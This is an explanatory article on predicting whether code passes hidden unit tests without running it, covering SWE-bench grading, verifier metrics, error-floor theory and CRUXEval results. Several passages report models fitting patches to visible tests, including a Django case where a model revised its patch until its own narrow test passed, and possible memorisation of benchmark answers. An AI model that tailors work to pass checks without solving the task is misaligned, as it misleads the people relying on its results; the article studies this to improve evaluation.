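# Predicting hidden unit-test outcomes from code without executing it

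## Hidden unit tests and the task of predicting their result

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one small part of a program and compares the result with a known answer. When a language model writes a program, whether it counts as correct very often depends on unit tests that the model usually does not see. Predicting the outcome of these hidden tests means reading the program and stating, without running it, whether it will pass. The predictor is normally another language model.

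Here is a function in the language Python, with one test:

```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]

assert median([5, 1, 3]) == 3
```

The function sorts a list of numbers and returns the middle item. The last line is the test, written as an assertion. Python continues if the comparison is true and stops with an error if it is false. This test passes. A second assertion, `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5`, would fail because the function returns the upper of the two middle numbers in an even-length list instead of averaging them.

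An author who knew that the first assertion was the only test could have written `return 3` and passed. Graders hide tests mainly for this reason, but code can also be fitted to visible tests without any intent to cheat. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. Someone had reported that Django's admin pages displayed JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotes instead of double quotes. A language model wrote a test with one sample value, `{"foo": "bar"}`, and then revised its patch (a set of edits to the code) until it passed. The revised patch converted the value to JSON and returned a blank placeholder whenever the conversion raised an error. It failed the developers' own test, which the model had not seen, because that test included a value that JSON cannot express and required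 its plain Python text as the result.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 of the 229 patches (21.8%) that passed the model-written test for their task failed the hidden tests. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) covers newer models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash and reports that between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible test still failed hidden ones.

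Visible tests also leak information. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes coding agents (language models that can open files and run commands) working through a series of requests on one codebase. When the tests for earlier requests stayed in the repository, scores rose by 4 to 5 percentage points for both GPT-5.6 and Fable 5. The old tests helped the agents avoid breaking finished work, and they also revealed names and conventions that the next request's tests relied on.

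### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Much of the research on predicting test results uses the grading rule from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 2,294 real programming problems from 12 popular Python projects. Each problem comes from an issue (a bug report or feature request) and the change that developers merged to resolve it. *SWE-bench* uses the change's edits to test files as the hidden tests and the remaining edits as the reference patch.

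They then ran the tests before and after applying the reference patch. The fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the patch and passed after it, check that the problem is fixed. The pass-to-pass tests, which passed both times, check that nothing else broke. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

To grade a patch, the program restores the repository to its state before the fix, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the test script. The verdict is "pass" only if every test on both lists passes. A test missing from the output counts as failed. A patch that still does not apply after an automatic attempt to repair its formatting scores zero.

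One task concerns `HuberRegressor`, a statistical routine in the library scikit-learn that crashed when its input data was true/false values. The task has one fail-to-pass test, which fits the routine to such data, and nine pass-to-pass tests of features such as sample weights and iteration limits. The developers fixed the crash by adding a setting to an existing validation call. Claude 2, a model from 2023, instead wrote a conversion function, which was clumsier but passed all ten tests. A predictor therefore can't rely on checking whether a patch resembles the developers' fix.

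A single failed test fails the patch. Of the 1,078 Claude 2 patches that applied cleanly in one of the 2023 experiments, 110 passed every test. Another 26 passed all their fail-to-pass tests but counted as failures because they broke something that had worked before. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that, under the same protocol, a partial fix scores no better than an attempt that produced no valid patch. A predictor therefore needs to find only one broken test to justify "fail", while "pass" is correct only if dozens of tests all pass. Some of the tests are unfair or too lax, but their results still determine the verdict.

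### Why anyone would predict the verdict

The usual reason for predicting test results rather than running the tests is to avoid the work of setting up an environment. Tests need the right version of the language, the right libraries and sometimes a database or other service. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists what a team has to prepare for each repository: a Docker image (a packaged system with the software installed), compatible dependencies, the relevant tests, scripts to run them and parsers to read the results.

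Automating the setup helps only partly, because many requirements don't show up until something crashes. Installing a package may reveal a missing compiler, and installing the compiler may reveal a missing system library. In *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction*, Pan, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tried several automatic methods on 200 Python repositories chosen because they need more than routine installation. Their own method built an environment for 81.0% of the repositories, leaving 38 without one, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code built one for 71.5%. Zeng and colleagues point out that private, enterprise and legacy code is often worse off, since it may lack a reproducible environment or a decent test suite. Without a test suite there is no test result to predict, and the predictor's score has to be used instead.

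Reinforcement learning multiplies the work of running tests, because a model attempts many tasks and each attempt must be judged to decide whether it earns a reward. In *Agentic Interpretation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the number of candidate patches at around 100,000 per training run, each of which can require a build, a container and a test run. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) give this workload as a reason for judging patches by reading the code. Predictions can also be used to select training examples. Zeng and colleagues scored 16,000 recorded attempts and trained a model on the 4,000 with the highest scores.

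An execution-free verifier scores or ranks programs without running tests, and ranking is perhaps its most direct use. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-Coder-Flash make 32 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks. Submitting one attempt resolved 51.6% of the problems, while submitting the attempt that their verifier scored highest resolved 62.0%. A graded score is also attractive for training, because a test suite gives zero to every failed attempt, however close it was to working.

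### What a predictor may see

The tests are hidden from the program's author. They may or may not be hidden from the predictor, and studies differ a good deal on this. The possible ingredients are:

- the code, either a whole function or a patch;
- the input on which the code will run, such as the list `[1, 2, 3, 4]` for `median`;
- the tests, which contain inputs together with the required results;
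- the repository, meaning all the surrounding code that a patch relies on or affects;
- the reference patch, which passes the hidden tests by construction;
- the task description, such as the text of the issue.

The code, the input and everything the code calls determine an ordinary program's output, so a wrong prediction made with all of that information is a mistake in reasoning. Someone who has only the description may have to guess what the tests check, even if they read it perfectly.

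All the predictors in the table below judge patches to real repositories. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), one model explores the repository and writes a checklist, and another grades each patch against it.

| Work | Hidden tests | Repository | Reference patch | Task description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | yes | yes | no | on one of two test sets |
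| Ugare and Chandra, patch against reference | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Zeng and colleagues | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | no | for the checklist only | no | yes |

Shum and colleagues' verifier doesn't fit neatly into these columns because it reads the full record of the agent's attempt, which can include the output of any tests the agent ran. The "no" entries also need a qualification, because many pass-to-pass tests are already in the repository, where a predictor with access can read them. The predictor still lacks the list of which old tests should pass after the fix. Ahmed and colleagues note the same about systems that write patches.

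### Scoring the predictions

To define the usual measures, suppose a predictor gives each of ten programs a score between 0 and 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as a prediction of "pass".

| Program | Score | Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | pass | pass |
| B | 0.90 | pass | pass |
| C | 0.85 | pass | **fail** |
| D | 0.80 | pass | pass |
| E | 0.75 | pass | pass |
| F | 0.70 | pass | pass |
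| G | 0.45 | fail | **pass** |
| H | 0.40 | fail | **pass** |
| I | 0.30 | fail | fail |
| J | 0.10 | fail | fail |

Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the verdict: 7 of 10, or 0.70.

Precision and recall depend on which class the predictor is meant to detect. He and colleagues choose bad patches, so the class of interest is "fail". Precision is then the share of "fail" predictions that are right. The predictor made four "fail" predictions (G, H, I, J), and two were right, so precision is 0.50. Recall is the share of failing programs that it identified. It identified two of three, missing C, so recall is 0.67. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.57, and it is low whenever either precision or recall is low.

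AUC depends on the scores but not on the cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen passing program has a higher score than a randomly chosen failing one, and chance would give 0.5. The passing program has the higher score in 16 of the table's 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of one passing and one failing program, so the AUC is 16/21 ≈ 0.76.

A predictor that always answers "pass" without reading the code also has an accuracy of 0.70, because seven of the ten programs pass. It catches no failing programs, so its recall and F1 for the "fail" class are zero, and its AUC is 0.5 because ties count as half. If "pass" were the class of interest, this predictor would have the higher F1, 0.82 against 0.77, so an F1 score means little unless the reader knows which class it describes.

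Real collections of programs are often at least this lopsided. Qwen3-Coder-Max, a stronger model that Shum and colleagues also tested, resolved 67.0% of SWE-bench Verified with single attempts, so "always pass" would be right about that share of its patches. Any earlier filter makes the skew worse. Among the programs in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* that had passed all visible tests, "always pass" would be right between 81.2% and 94.4% of the time, and a further check would be most useful for these programs.

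Language models drift towards the baseline of always predicting "pass" without being told to. He et al. built a test set of 128 patches, half passing and half failing, so that this baseline would have an accuracy of exactly 0.5. MiniMax M2.5, run as a plain agent that could see the tests, reached an accuracy of 0.547 and an F1 of 0.171 for the "fail" class. These figures imply that it rejected six patches, all correctly, and accepted the other 58 bad ones. In a collection where 90% of patches pass, the same behaviour would give an accuracy of about 0.91. It would also make a poor training reward, because wrongly accepting a patch reinforces bad work in the model being trained, whereas wrongly rejecting one only loses a sample.

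The skew does not affect AUC, because each comparison pairs one passing program with one failing program, regardless of how many there are of each. Raghavendra and colleagues report an AUC of 0.886 for their checklist scores. However, AUC measures only ranking, and a verifier can rank well but be badly calibrated, meaning that its scores do not match real success rates. Shum and colleagues give the example of a verifier that assigns a score of 0.9 to attempts that succeed only 60% of the time. A training process that uses the scores as rewards would give each of those attempts a reward of 0.9.

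If some tasks are easy and others nearly impossible, a predictor can score well on both accuracy and AUC, even on a balanced test set, by estimating the task's difficulty and mostly ignoring the patch. He and colleagues guarded against this in their second test set, drawn from a benchmark called DeepSWE, by pairing a passing and a failing attempt at the same task by the same model configuration. A prediction based only on the task is the same for both patches, so it is wrong for one of them.

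## How missing test content and imperfect simulation each cause errors

A prediction can be wrong because of a misreading of the code or a wrong guess about a detail in the unseen tests. More computation can correct a misreading, but it can't recover an arbitrary choice that appears nowhere in the material provided. In principle, classification theory can be used to work out how much of an error rate comes from each cause.

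### The lowest possible error

Grading takes the code, the repository and the tests and returns a verdict Y, either pass or fail. Let X be the part of this material that the predictor sees. Let η(x) = P(Y = pass | X = x), the share of cases that pass among those where the predictor sees x.

Suppose a predictor sees only the `median` function, which is wrong for even-length lists, and the request "return the median". Suppose also that 70% of people who write tests for this request include an even-length list (the figure is invented). The function fails their tests and passes everyone else's, so η = 0.3. Always answering "pass" is wrong 70% of the time, and always answering "fail" is wrong 30% of the time. Choosing between the answers at random gives an error rate between the two. The predictor can't do better than 30%, because its input is the same whichever tests were written.

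In general "pass" is wrong with probability 1 − η(x) and "fail" with probability η(x), so the best answer has the smaller of these as its error. Averaging over all cases, which E denotes, gives a floor under every predictor's error rate:

```
floor = E[ min( η(X), 1 − η(X) ) ]
```

The Bayes error is the lowest expected error that any classifier can achieve (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022, *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*). For hidden tests that always give the same result on the same code, it equals the missing-content error.

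Simulation error is the predictor's actual error rate minus the floor. It covers the errors that a better reasoner with the same material would avoid. Each prediction that differs from the best answer adds |2η(x) − 1| to the expected number of errors. This is one full error if every test author would accept the patch, and zero if η = 0.5, because both answers are then equally likely to be wrong.

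If the predictor sees the code, the repository and the tests, and the run is deterministic, then X determines Y. Every η(x) is 0 or 1, so the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x) is always 0, and the error floor is zero. All remaining errors are simulation errors, even if the program runs for hours and nobody could trace it by hand. Some patches have no missing-content error even when the tests are hidden. For example, a patch with a syntax error that stops the program from loading will fail whatever the tests contain.

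### Flaky tests and changing environments

A flaky test can both pass and fail on the same version of the code. If a patch passes in a fraction q of runs, even a perfect reasoner who sees everything is wrong with probability min(q, 1 − q). This randomness raises the minimum achievable error even when no test content is missing, so it should be counted separately.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (2014), Luo, Hariri and colleagues examined 201 code changes that probably fixed flaky tests in Apache Software Foundation projects. They could classify the cause in 161 cases, and in 74 of these the test started an operation and didn't properly wait for it to finish. One test for the database HBase started a server, paused for two seconds and then checked that the server was online, so it failed whenever the server took longer. Someone reading that test can see the risk but can't tell whether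 a given run will pass. Flaky tests caused 4.56% of test failures at Google at the time, and *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022) cites a report that about 16% of Google's tests were flaky.

Benchmark verdicts appear to be much steadier. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reran 1,929 archived evaluations from SWE-bench Verified six times each, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one. Only two evaluations gave inconsistent results, both on the same task. Even if those two were equally likely to pass or fail, they would add only about 0.05 percentage points to the error floor.

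In another 23 evaluations (1.19%), the reruns agreed with each other but not with the archived verdict. Nine involved tests that fetch a web page, which the isolated test machines couldn't reach. Seven followed a revision of the official list of required tests. The last seven concerned one Django task, and the disagreement disappeared on a second machine. Verdicts therefore also depend on the network, the machine and the current test list, information that predictors rarely have. The evaluations came from only three repositories, so other collections may be noisier.

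Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports a larger effect, a rise of 1.54 percentage points in SWE-bench scores when available memory was five times the baseline. But the memory limit also applied while the agent was writing its patch, so this figure doesn't isolate noise in grading.

### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a predictor judges 1,000 patches without seeing the tests, none of which are flaky. For 800 patches, the code and the description are enough to determine whether the tests pass. For the other 200, the outcome depends on a detail that the description doesn't specify, such as whether a function should return an empty list or raise an error when it receives no data.

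Suppose the test authors chose each option half the time and nothing in the material indicates which one they chose. The best possible reasoner would make no errors on the 800 cases and 100 errors on the 200. A predictor with 180 errors could remove 80 of them by reasoning better, which would bring it to the maximum accuracy of 90%.

Suppose 80% of the authors followed the same convention and a careful reader could identify it. Assuming that convention every time produces 40 errors, so 140 of the predictor's 180 errors are now removable.

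| How the 200 open cases split | Unavoidable errors | Removable errors out of 180 | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 100 | 80 | 90% |
| 80:20 | 40 | 140 | 96% |

Missing test content reduces ranking quality less than it reduces accuracy. Suppose 500 of the 800 settled patches pass and 300 fail. In the 50:50 version, the best possible scores put those 500 at the top, the 300 at the bottom and the 200 open cases tied in between. Of the 600 × 400 = 240,000 pairs of one passing and one failing patch, only the 10,000 in which both patches are open cases can't be ordered better than chance. The AUC could therefore still reach 0.979, even though one in ten of the pass-or-fail predictions is bound to be wrong.

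In practice η is unknown, so Ishida and colleagues estimate the floor by collecting several labels for each case, using the share of positive labels as η, and averaging the smaller of the positive and negative shares across cases. For patches, this would mean asking several people to independently write tests from the same description and running every patch against every set. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proved that the expected estimate is never above the true floor and approaches it as the number of labels per case grows. In the 50:50 example, two sets of tests per patch would give an average estimate of 50 unavoidable errors, when the true number is 100. With only one set per task, which is what SWE-bench supplies, every share is 0 or 1 and the estimate is zero whatever the true floor is.

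A verifier's scores can't be used to estimate the error floor, even if they are perfectly calibrated. Ushio and colleagues give the example of a predictor that always outputs the overall success rate. If 67% of patches pass, a score of 0.67 for every patch is calibrated, but entering it in the formula gives a floor of 33% even if the true floor is zero. A predictor's measured error rate does give an upper bound on the floor. If a predictor is wrong 18% of the time, the floor for such tasks is at most about 18%.

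### Whose tests the floor describes

The probability η describes a population of tasks and test authors, since any single patch either passes or fails once the tests are written. The floor therefore depends on the population. Developers who write tests after fixing a bug may check the exact wording of a new error message, which someone writing tests from the bug report alone would have no reason to choose. The same patches, with the same descriptions, could have a high floor under the developers' tests and a low one under tests written from the report.

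Inferring what the hidden tests probably check also takes computation. A predictor with access to the repository could read a hundred old tests and find that the project's tests always include empty inputs. In the 80:20 example, a predictor that missed this convention and picked at random would make 100 errors on the open cases instead of 40. The 60 extra errors count as simulation error by the definition above, even though the predictor may have analyzed every line of the patch correctly. So when tests are hidden, longer reasoning may improve predictions through better guesses about the tests, without the model tracing code any more accurately.

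A model may also have memorized the tests from its training data. It can then beat the floor because it has information that isn't in X. Ushio and colleagues treat a result better than the theoretical limit as a possible sign of training on the test set.

### Correct code and passing code

Whether code is correct and whether it passes the tests are different questions. A weak test suite accepts some incorrect programs. For example, a suite with only odd-length lists would accept a `median` function that mishandles even-length lists. An overspecified test rejects some correct programs because it requires a detail that the task description leaves open. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) checks suspected overspecified tests by loosening only the unstated requirement and regrading the failed patches. If a patch then passes every test, that requirement was the only reason it had failed.

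Confusing whether a patch is correct with whether it passes the tests also causes errors. Suppose an experimenter shows a model the tests, asks whether each of 1,000 patches is correct, and scores the answers against the test results. If the tests reject 30 correct patches and accept no incorrect ones, a model that judges correctness perfectly gets 30 answers wrong, even though it has all the test content and misreads none of the code. These errors still count toward the excess over the floor, because a model asked to predict the test results could have avoided them.

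A predictor that replaces a benchmark's grader should reproduce the tests' verdict, even when the tests are unfair. A developer deciding whether to adopt a patch cares more about whether the code is correct, but a verifier trained on test verdicts may have learned the tests' quirks along with the signs of working code.

### Separating the errors by experiment

An experimenter can show or hide the tests, and can let the predictor run the code or only read it. Crossing these choices gives four conditions:

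| | Code run | Code only read |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests shown** | Ordinary grading; only flakiness and changes in the environment remain | Simulation error |
| **Tests hidden** | Missing-content error, plus poor guesses about the tests | Missing-content error and simulation error together |

In output prediction, as with a visible test that can't be run, the predictor knows the input, so its misses are simulation errors. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), the strongest setting predicted 93.0% of final outputs exactly for shorter inputs and 77.0% for longer ones. *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs* (2026) covers actual tests, and the model sees both the test file and the code it executes. GPT-5.5 was almost always right when it predicted a failure (precision 0.987) but missed about a quarter of the failing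 tests (recall 0.735).

An agent that runs a patch against its own tests can execute code but can't see the hidden tests. In this setting, Ahmed and colleagues counted patches that passed a model-written test but failed the hidden ones. Their count doesn't isolate errors caused by missing test content, because a single test leaves much of a patch's behaviour unchecked and further runs might have exposed some of the bugs.

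Letting the predictor run the code doesn't change the minimum error rate set by missing test content, because an unlimited reasoner could already work out the result of any run. If errors fall when the predictor can run code, the drop comes from a reduction in simulation error.

It is tempting to measure missing content in a similar way, by subtracting the error with tests shown from the error with tests hidden. For deterministic tests, the subtraction gives:

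```
error(hidden) − error(shown)
    = missing-content error
      + [ simulation error(hidden) − simulation error(shown) ]
```

The bracket is zero only if the predictor makes equally many simulation errors in both conditions, and there is little reason to expect that. Visible tests supply concrete inputs, so a predictor can follow one path through the code instead of considering everything a test author might try. They also show which functions matter. But with visible tests, the predictor also has to work out exact values and keep track of many tests at once.

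In *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?*, Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) asked five models 480 questions about test runs in 12 Python repositories, such as which lines execute or how often a loop repeats. The best model answered 37.7% correctly. Questions about a whole suite were among the hardest, and a common mistake was to extrapolate from a few tests instead of working through them all. Listing the exact lines executed requires much more detail than answering "pass" or "fail", so the low score is weak evidence of how accurately models predict verdicts.

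In the 50:50 example, the predictor made 180 errors with the tests hidden, 100 of them unavoidable because the test content was missing. Subtracting the errors it makes with the tests visible can misestimate that 100. If visible tests made tracing easy and it made 30 errors, the result would be 150, which is 50% too high. If a long test file confused it and it made 120 errors, the result would be 60, which is 40% too low.

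### Information that a limited reasoner can use

The floor assumes unlimited computation, so it can be a poor guide to a real model's accuracy. For example, a program might compute a cryptographic hash (a scrambled fingerprint) of a known word, with a test that passes if the hash's first bit is 0. The floor is zero when everything is in view, but a model that can carry out only a few of the steps will do no better than a coin flip.

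Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure called V-information for this situation. V is a class of predictors, for instance all those that a certain kind of neural network can implement. Each predictor assigns probabilities to the possible verdicts, either after seeing X or after seeing nothing (∅). Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual verdict, so confident mistakes cost a lot. The two definitions are:

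```
H_V(Y | X)  = lowest average penalty that any predictor in V achieves with X
I_V(X → Y)  = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)
```

I_V measures how much X can lower the best penalty this class achieves. Xu and colleagues require that predictors in V can always ignore X, so extra material can't make the best penalty worse. Enlarging V can't make it worse either. If V contains every possible function, I_V equals Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

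Suppose half of all patches pass, so the average penalty without seeing the code or tests is 1 bit (using base-2 logarithms). With only the tests hidden, the best predictor in the class is right 80% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.8. Its average penalty is 0.72 bits, so the code is worth 0.28 bits to this class. With the tests shown, the best predictor is right 90% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.9. Its average penalty falls to 0.47 bits, so the code and tests together are worth 0.53 bits. The tests therefore add 0.25 bits for predictors in this class that already have the code. *Data Checklist* (2024) calls this kind of comparison conditional V-information. A reasoner with unlimited computation would get the full 1 bit from the code and deterministic tests.

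V-information also explains why running code helps. Processing X can increase its V-information about Y, but not its Shannon information, so in Shannon's theory a record of the program's run adds nothing to the code and the tests. Xu and colleagues use the example of an encrypted message, which fully determines the plain text but is nearly useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. Similarly, running a program gives a model that can't trace it information that the code and tests already determine but the model can't extract from them.

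The measure doesn't solve the subtraction problem, since the 0.25 bits still combine new content with easier reasoning. Its value is also specific to one class of models and would differ for a stronger class. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea by separating the structure that a limited observer can learn from whatever looks random to it. One of its examples is the pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program whose output no efficient observer can distinguish from chance without knowing the starting number. A predictor reading a program can often see that number, and then it only needs to work through the steps. However, no amount of computation would reveal which of two equally likely conventions a hidden test follows.

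### From single tests to a verdict

Since one failed test fails the patch, small errors on single tests accumulate. Suppose a predictor judges each test separately with 98% accuracy and answers "pass" only if it expects every test to pass. If its errors are independent, it has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of accepting a patch that passes all 50 of its tests, so it would reject nearly two thirds of such patches. To accept 90% of them, it would need about 99.8% accuracy on each test.

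The same arithmetic makes the predictor look better than it is on bad patches. Suppose one of the 50 tests fails, and the predictor recognises such a failure only half the time but is 98% accurate on passing tests. It would still reject 81% of these patches, because it often raises a false alarm on at least one of the other 49 tests.

In practice, errors are correlated because tests share code. A predictor that misreads a function will probably be wrong about most of the tests that depend on it. If the 50 tests fell into five groups of ten, each entirely right or entirely wrong, the chance of a perfect set would be 0.98^5, or about 90%. Extrapolating from a few tests to a whole suite, as Taherkhani and colleagues observed, would also link the errors.

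Uneven difficulty has the opposite effect. A predictor that is always right about 48 tests and flips a coin for the other two also averages 98%, but it gets all 50 right only 25% of the time. Some unevenness is likely, because many pass-to-pass tests probably never run the changed code. Accuracy on single tests is therefore a weak guide to accuracy on verdicts, so researchers have to measure verdict accuracy directly.

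Yadavally, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes*, built a predictor of this kind with Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model. They showed it a patch and one new test at a time, and counted the patch as failing if it expected any of those tests to fail. Its accuracy on single tests was 84.8%, against 75.0% for random guesses weighted by how often tests passed. But 85% of the tests passed, so answering "pass" every time would have done just as well. Even after they added a rule that treated unsure answers about long tests as failures, the system identified only 10.3% of the failing tests. The predictor's main weakness was overlooking failures, whereas independent errors at 98% accuracy would have made it reject too many good patches.

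## CRUXEval and the prediction of short functions' outputs

The easiest case for a predictor is a short function with a visible test. The test `assert f(x) == y` states the input x and the expected value y, so anyone who knows f(x) can tell whether the test passes. Anyone who could predict the result for every possible y would also know f(x), because it is the only value that passes. Predicting a function's output and predicting the result of a visible test are therefore the same problem, and if the function is deterministic, every wrong prediction is an error in simulating the code.

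The two accuracy figures can still differ. Suppose a model predicts 80% of outputs correctly and answers "pass" only when its predicted output equals y. It would classify 80% of the passing tests correctly but nearly all of the failing ones, because it would accept a failing test only if its mistake happened to match the wrong expected value. A model that accepts most failing programs probably isn't predicting the output and comparing it with y.

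### The 800 functions

*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) turns output prediction into a benchmark of 800 Python functions, each 3 to 13 lines long and paired with one input. The functions were generated by Code Llama 34B, an open model from Meta. Each prompt named one of 69 built-in methods for text, lists and dictionaries, and asked the model to write a function using that method and supply five inputs. This produced about 102,000 functions and 489,000 input-output pairs. The correct outputs came from running the code.

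Gu and colleagues then filtered out functions that needed heavy calculation or could give varying results, to keep problems that a good programmer could solve in about a minute without taking notes. A function had to be 75 to 300 characters long, finish within two seconds and raise no error. It couldn't import other code, use decimal numbers or involve randomness, and any whole-number operation needed at least one operand no greater than 3. The team drew the final 800 at random from the remaining functions and estimated that this sampling adds noise of about 1.5 percentage points to a model's score.

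In the output task, the model sees the function and completes `assert f(input) == ??`. In the input task, it completes `assert f(??) == output`, and any input that produces the output counts. Python runs the completed line to check the answer. These were some of the scores in 2024, with the model either answering directly or reasoning step by step first:

| Model | Output, direct | Output, step by step | Input, direct | Input, step by step |
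|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 34B | 41.1% | 46.0% | 46.5% | 50.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 49.2% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4 | 63.4% | 81.9% | 67.1% | 74.8% |

Step-by-step reasoning helped more with predicting outputs than inputs, which makes sense because finding an output only requires following the program forwards. It could also make a prediction worse. GPT-4 correctly predicted the effect of replacing `77777` in `7747777722` when it answered directly, but when it reasoned step by step, it wrongly concluded that the string didn't contain `77777`.

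With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 gave wrong answers 18.1% of the time on average across the 800 output problems, but it failed all ten attempts on only 54 of them (6.8%). So more than half of its errors were probably on problems that it solved on another attempt.

### Tracing one function by hand

One of the functions that GPT-4 got wrong adds items to a list while reading from the same list. Here is an equivalent version:

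```python
def f(items):
    size = len(items)
    for back in range(size - 1, 0, -1):
        items.append(items[-back])
    return items

assert f([2, 6, 1, 3, 1]) == ??
```

In Python, negative positions count from the end of a list, so `items[-1]` is the last item and `items[-4]` is the fourth from the end. The list starts with five items, so `back` takes the values 4, 3, 2 and 1. On each pass, the function copies `items[-back]` to the end of the list.

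| Position | List before the step | Item copied to the end |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1 | 6 |
| −3 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6 | 3 |
| −2 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3 | 6 |
| −1 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6 | 6 |

The result is `[2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6]`. GPT-4 answered `[2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1, 3, 1]`, which is what the function would return if it read every item from the original list. The first copied item is right because the list hasn't grown yet, but the next three are wrong. If a test used GPT-4's list as the expected value, the test would fail, but a predictor that made the same mistake would predict that it passes. This could realistically happen when a similar model wrote the test.

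Misleading names caused another error. One function takes two pieces of text called `prefix` and `s` and returns `str.removeprefix(prefix, s)`, which removes `s` from the start of `prefix`, the opposite of what the names suggest. It returns `'hymi'` unchanged when called with `'hymi'` and `'hymifulhxhzpnyihyf'`, because the shorter text doesn't begin with the longer one. GPT-4 instead removed `'hymi'` from the longer text, even with step-by-step reasoning. Names seem to have mattered less on average, at least for Code Llama 34B, whose output prediction score fell only from 41.1% to 39.1% when Gu and colleagues replaced the variable names with labels such as `x1`.

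### Near-perfect scores and altered problems

The best models now get almost all of the original problems right. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, measured 99.1% accuracy for both GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. CRUXEval can therefore no longer separate the strongest models, but *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* found that longer executions still cause many errors.

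Spiess and colleagues then changed the problems' inputs, keeping their data types, and obtained ten new inputs that ran without an error for each of 684 programs. Separately, they rewrote the code without changing its behaviour, for example by turning `for` loops into `while` loops, swapping blocks or operands, and inserting code that has no effect. They also renamed all the variables, using common names from 50 popular Python projects, so that each name looked ordinary but was unrelated to the variable's role.

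| Model | Original inputs | New inputs | Programs with all ten new inputs right | Rewritten code | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% | 87.9% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% |

The last two columns come from a separate comparison in which the three models scored between 97.2% and 99.2% on the unaltered code.

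GPT-5.2's errors on new inputs were concentrated in certain programs. It got all ten inputs right for 56% of programs, but would have done so for only about 10% (0.796^10) if its errors had been independent. In the programs where it made any mistake, it missed an average of between four and five inputs. It seems to have handled some functions reliably and others quite poorly, a pattern that can't be seen by testing only one input per function.

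Some of the changed inputs made the program crash, and Spiess and colleagues put these in a separate set. GPT-5.2 named the right error in only 14.8% of these cases, against 48.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 72.0% for GPT-5 Nano. Much of the shortfall came from the original CRUXEval prompt, which calls for an output value and doesn't mention errors. With an added instruction about errors and an example, the scores rose to 80.6%, 98.2% and 88.5% respectively. Prompts for test prediction should therefore allow for crashes, because a model that gives a plausible return value for a crashing program may predict a pass.

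### Memorised answers or fragile reasoning

GPT-5.2's fall of almost 20 points on new inputs has two obvious explanations. CRUXEval has been public since 2024, so the model may have learned the original answers during training. Or small changes may cause errors in its reasoning about code.

Fragile reasoning is a reasonable explanation for the drop on renamed variables, since a misleading name can suggest the wrong operation. It is a much weaker explanation for the drop on new inputs. A model that merely reasons unreliably should do about as badly on the original inputs as on the new ones, because the original inputs were arbitrary too and the new ones don't seem much harder. The 11 open models in the comparison lost only 1.1 points on average on the new inputs, and Gemini 3 Pro lost nothing.

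Memorisation could explain the difference only if it were nearly complete. If GPT-5.2 could work out 79.6% of the answers and got its other correct answers from memory, it would need to have memorised about 96% of the original problems to reach 99.1%.

However, when Spiess and colleagues reran the same functions and original inputs with a prompt that also told the model to track data types and watch for errors, GPT-5.2's score fell from 99.1% to 76.2%, about the same as its 76.0% on the new inputs. The other two models did about as well as before or slightly better. In roughly 4% of the cases GPT-5.2 had previously answered correctly, it now predicted an error that didn't occur, and Spiess and colleagues couldn't explain the remaining losses. If the model had memorised the answers, it could apparently recall them only when given the published prompt's exact wording.

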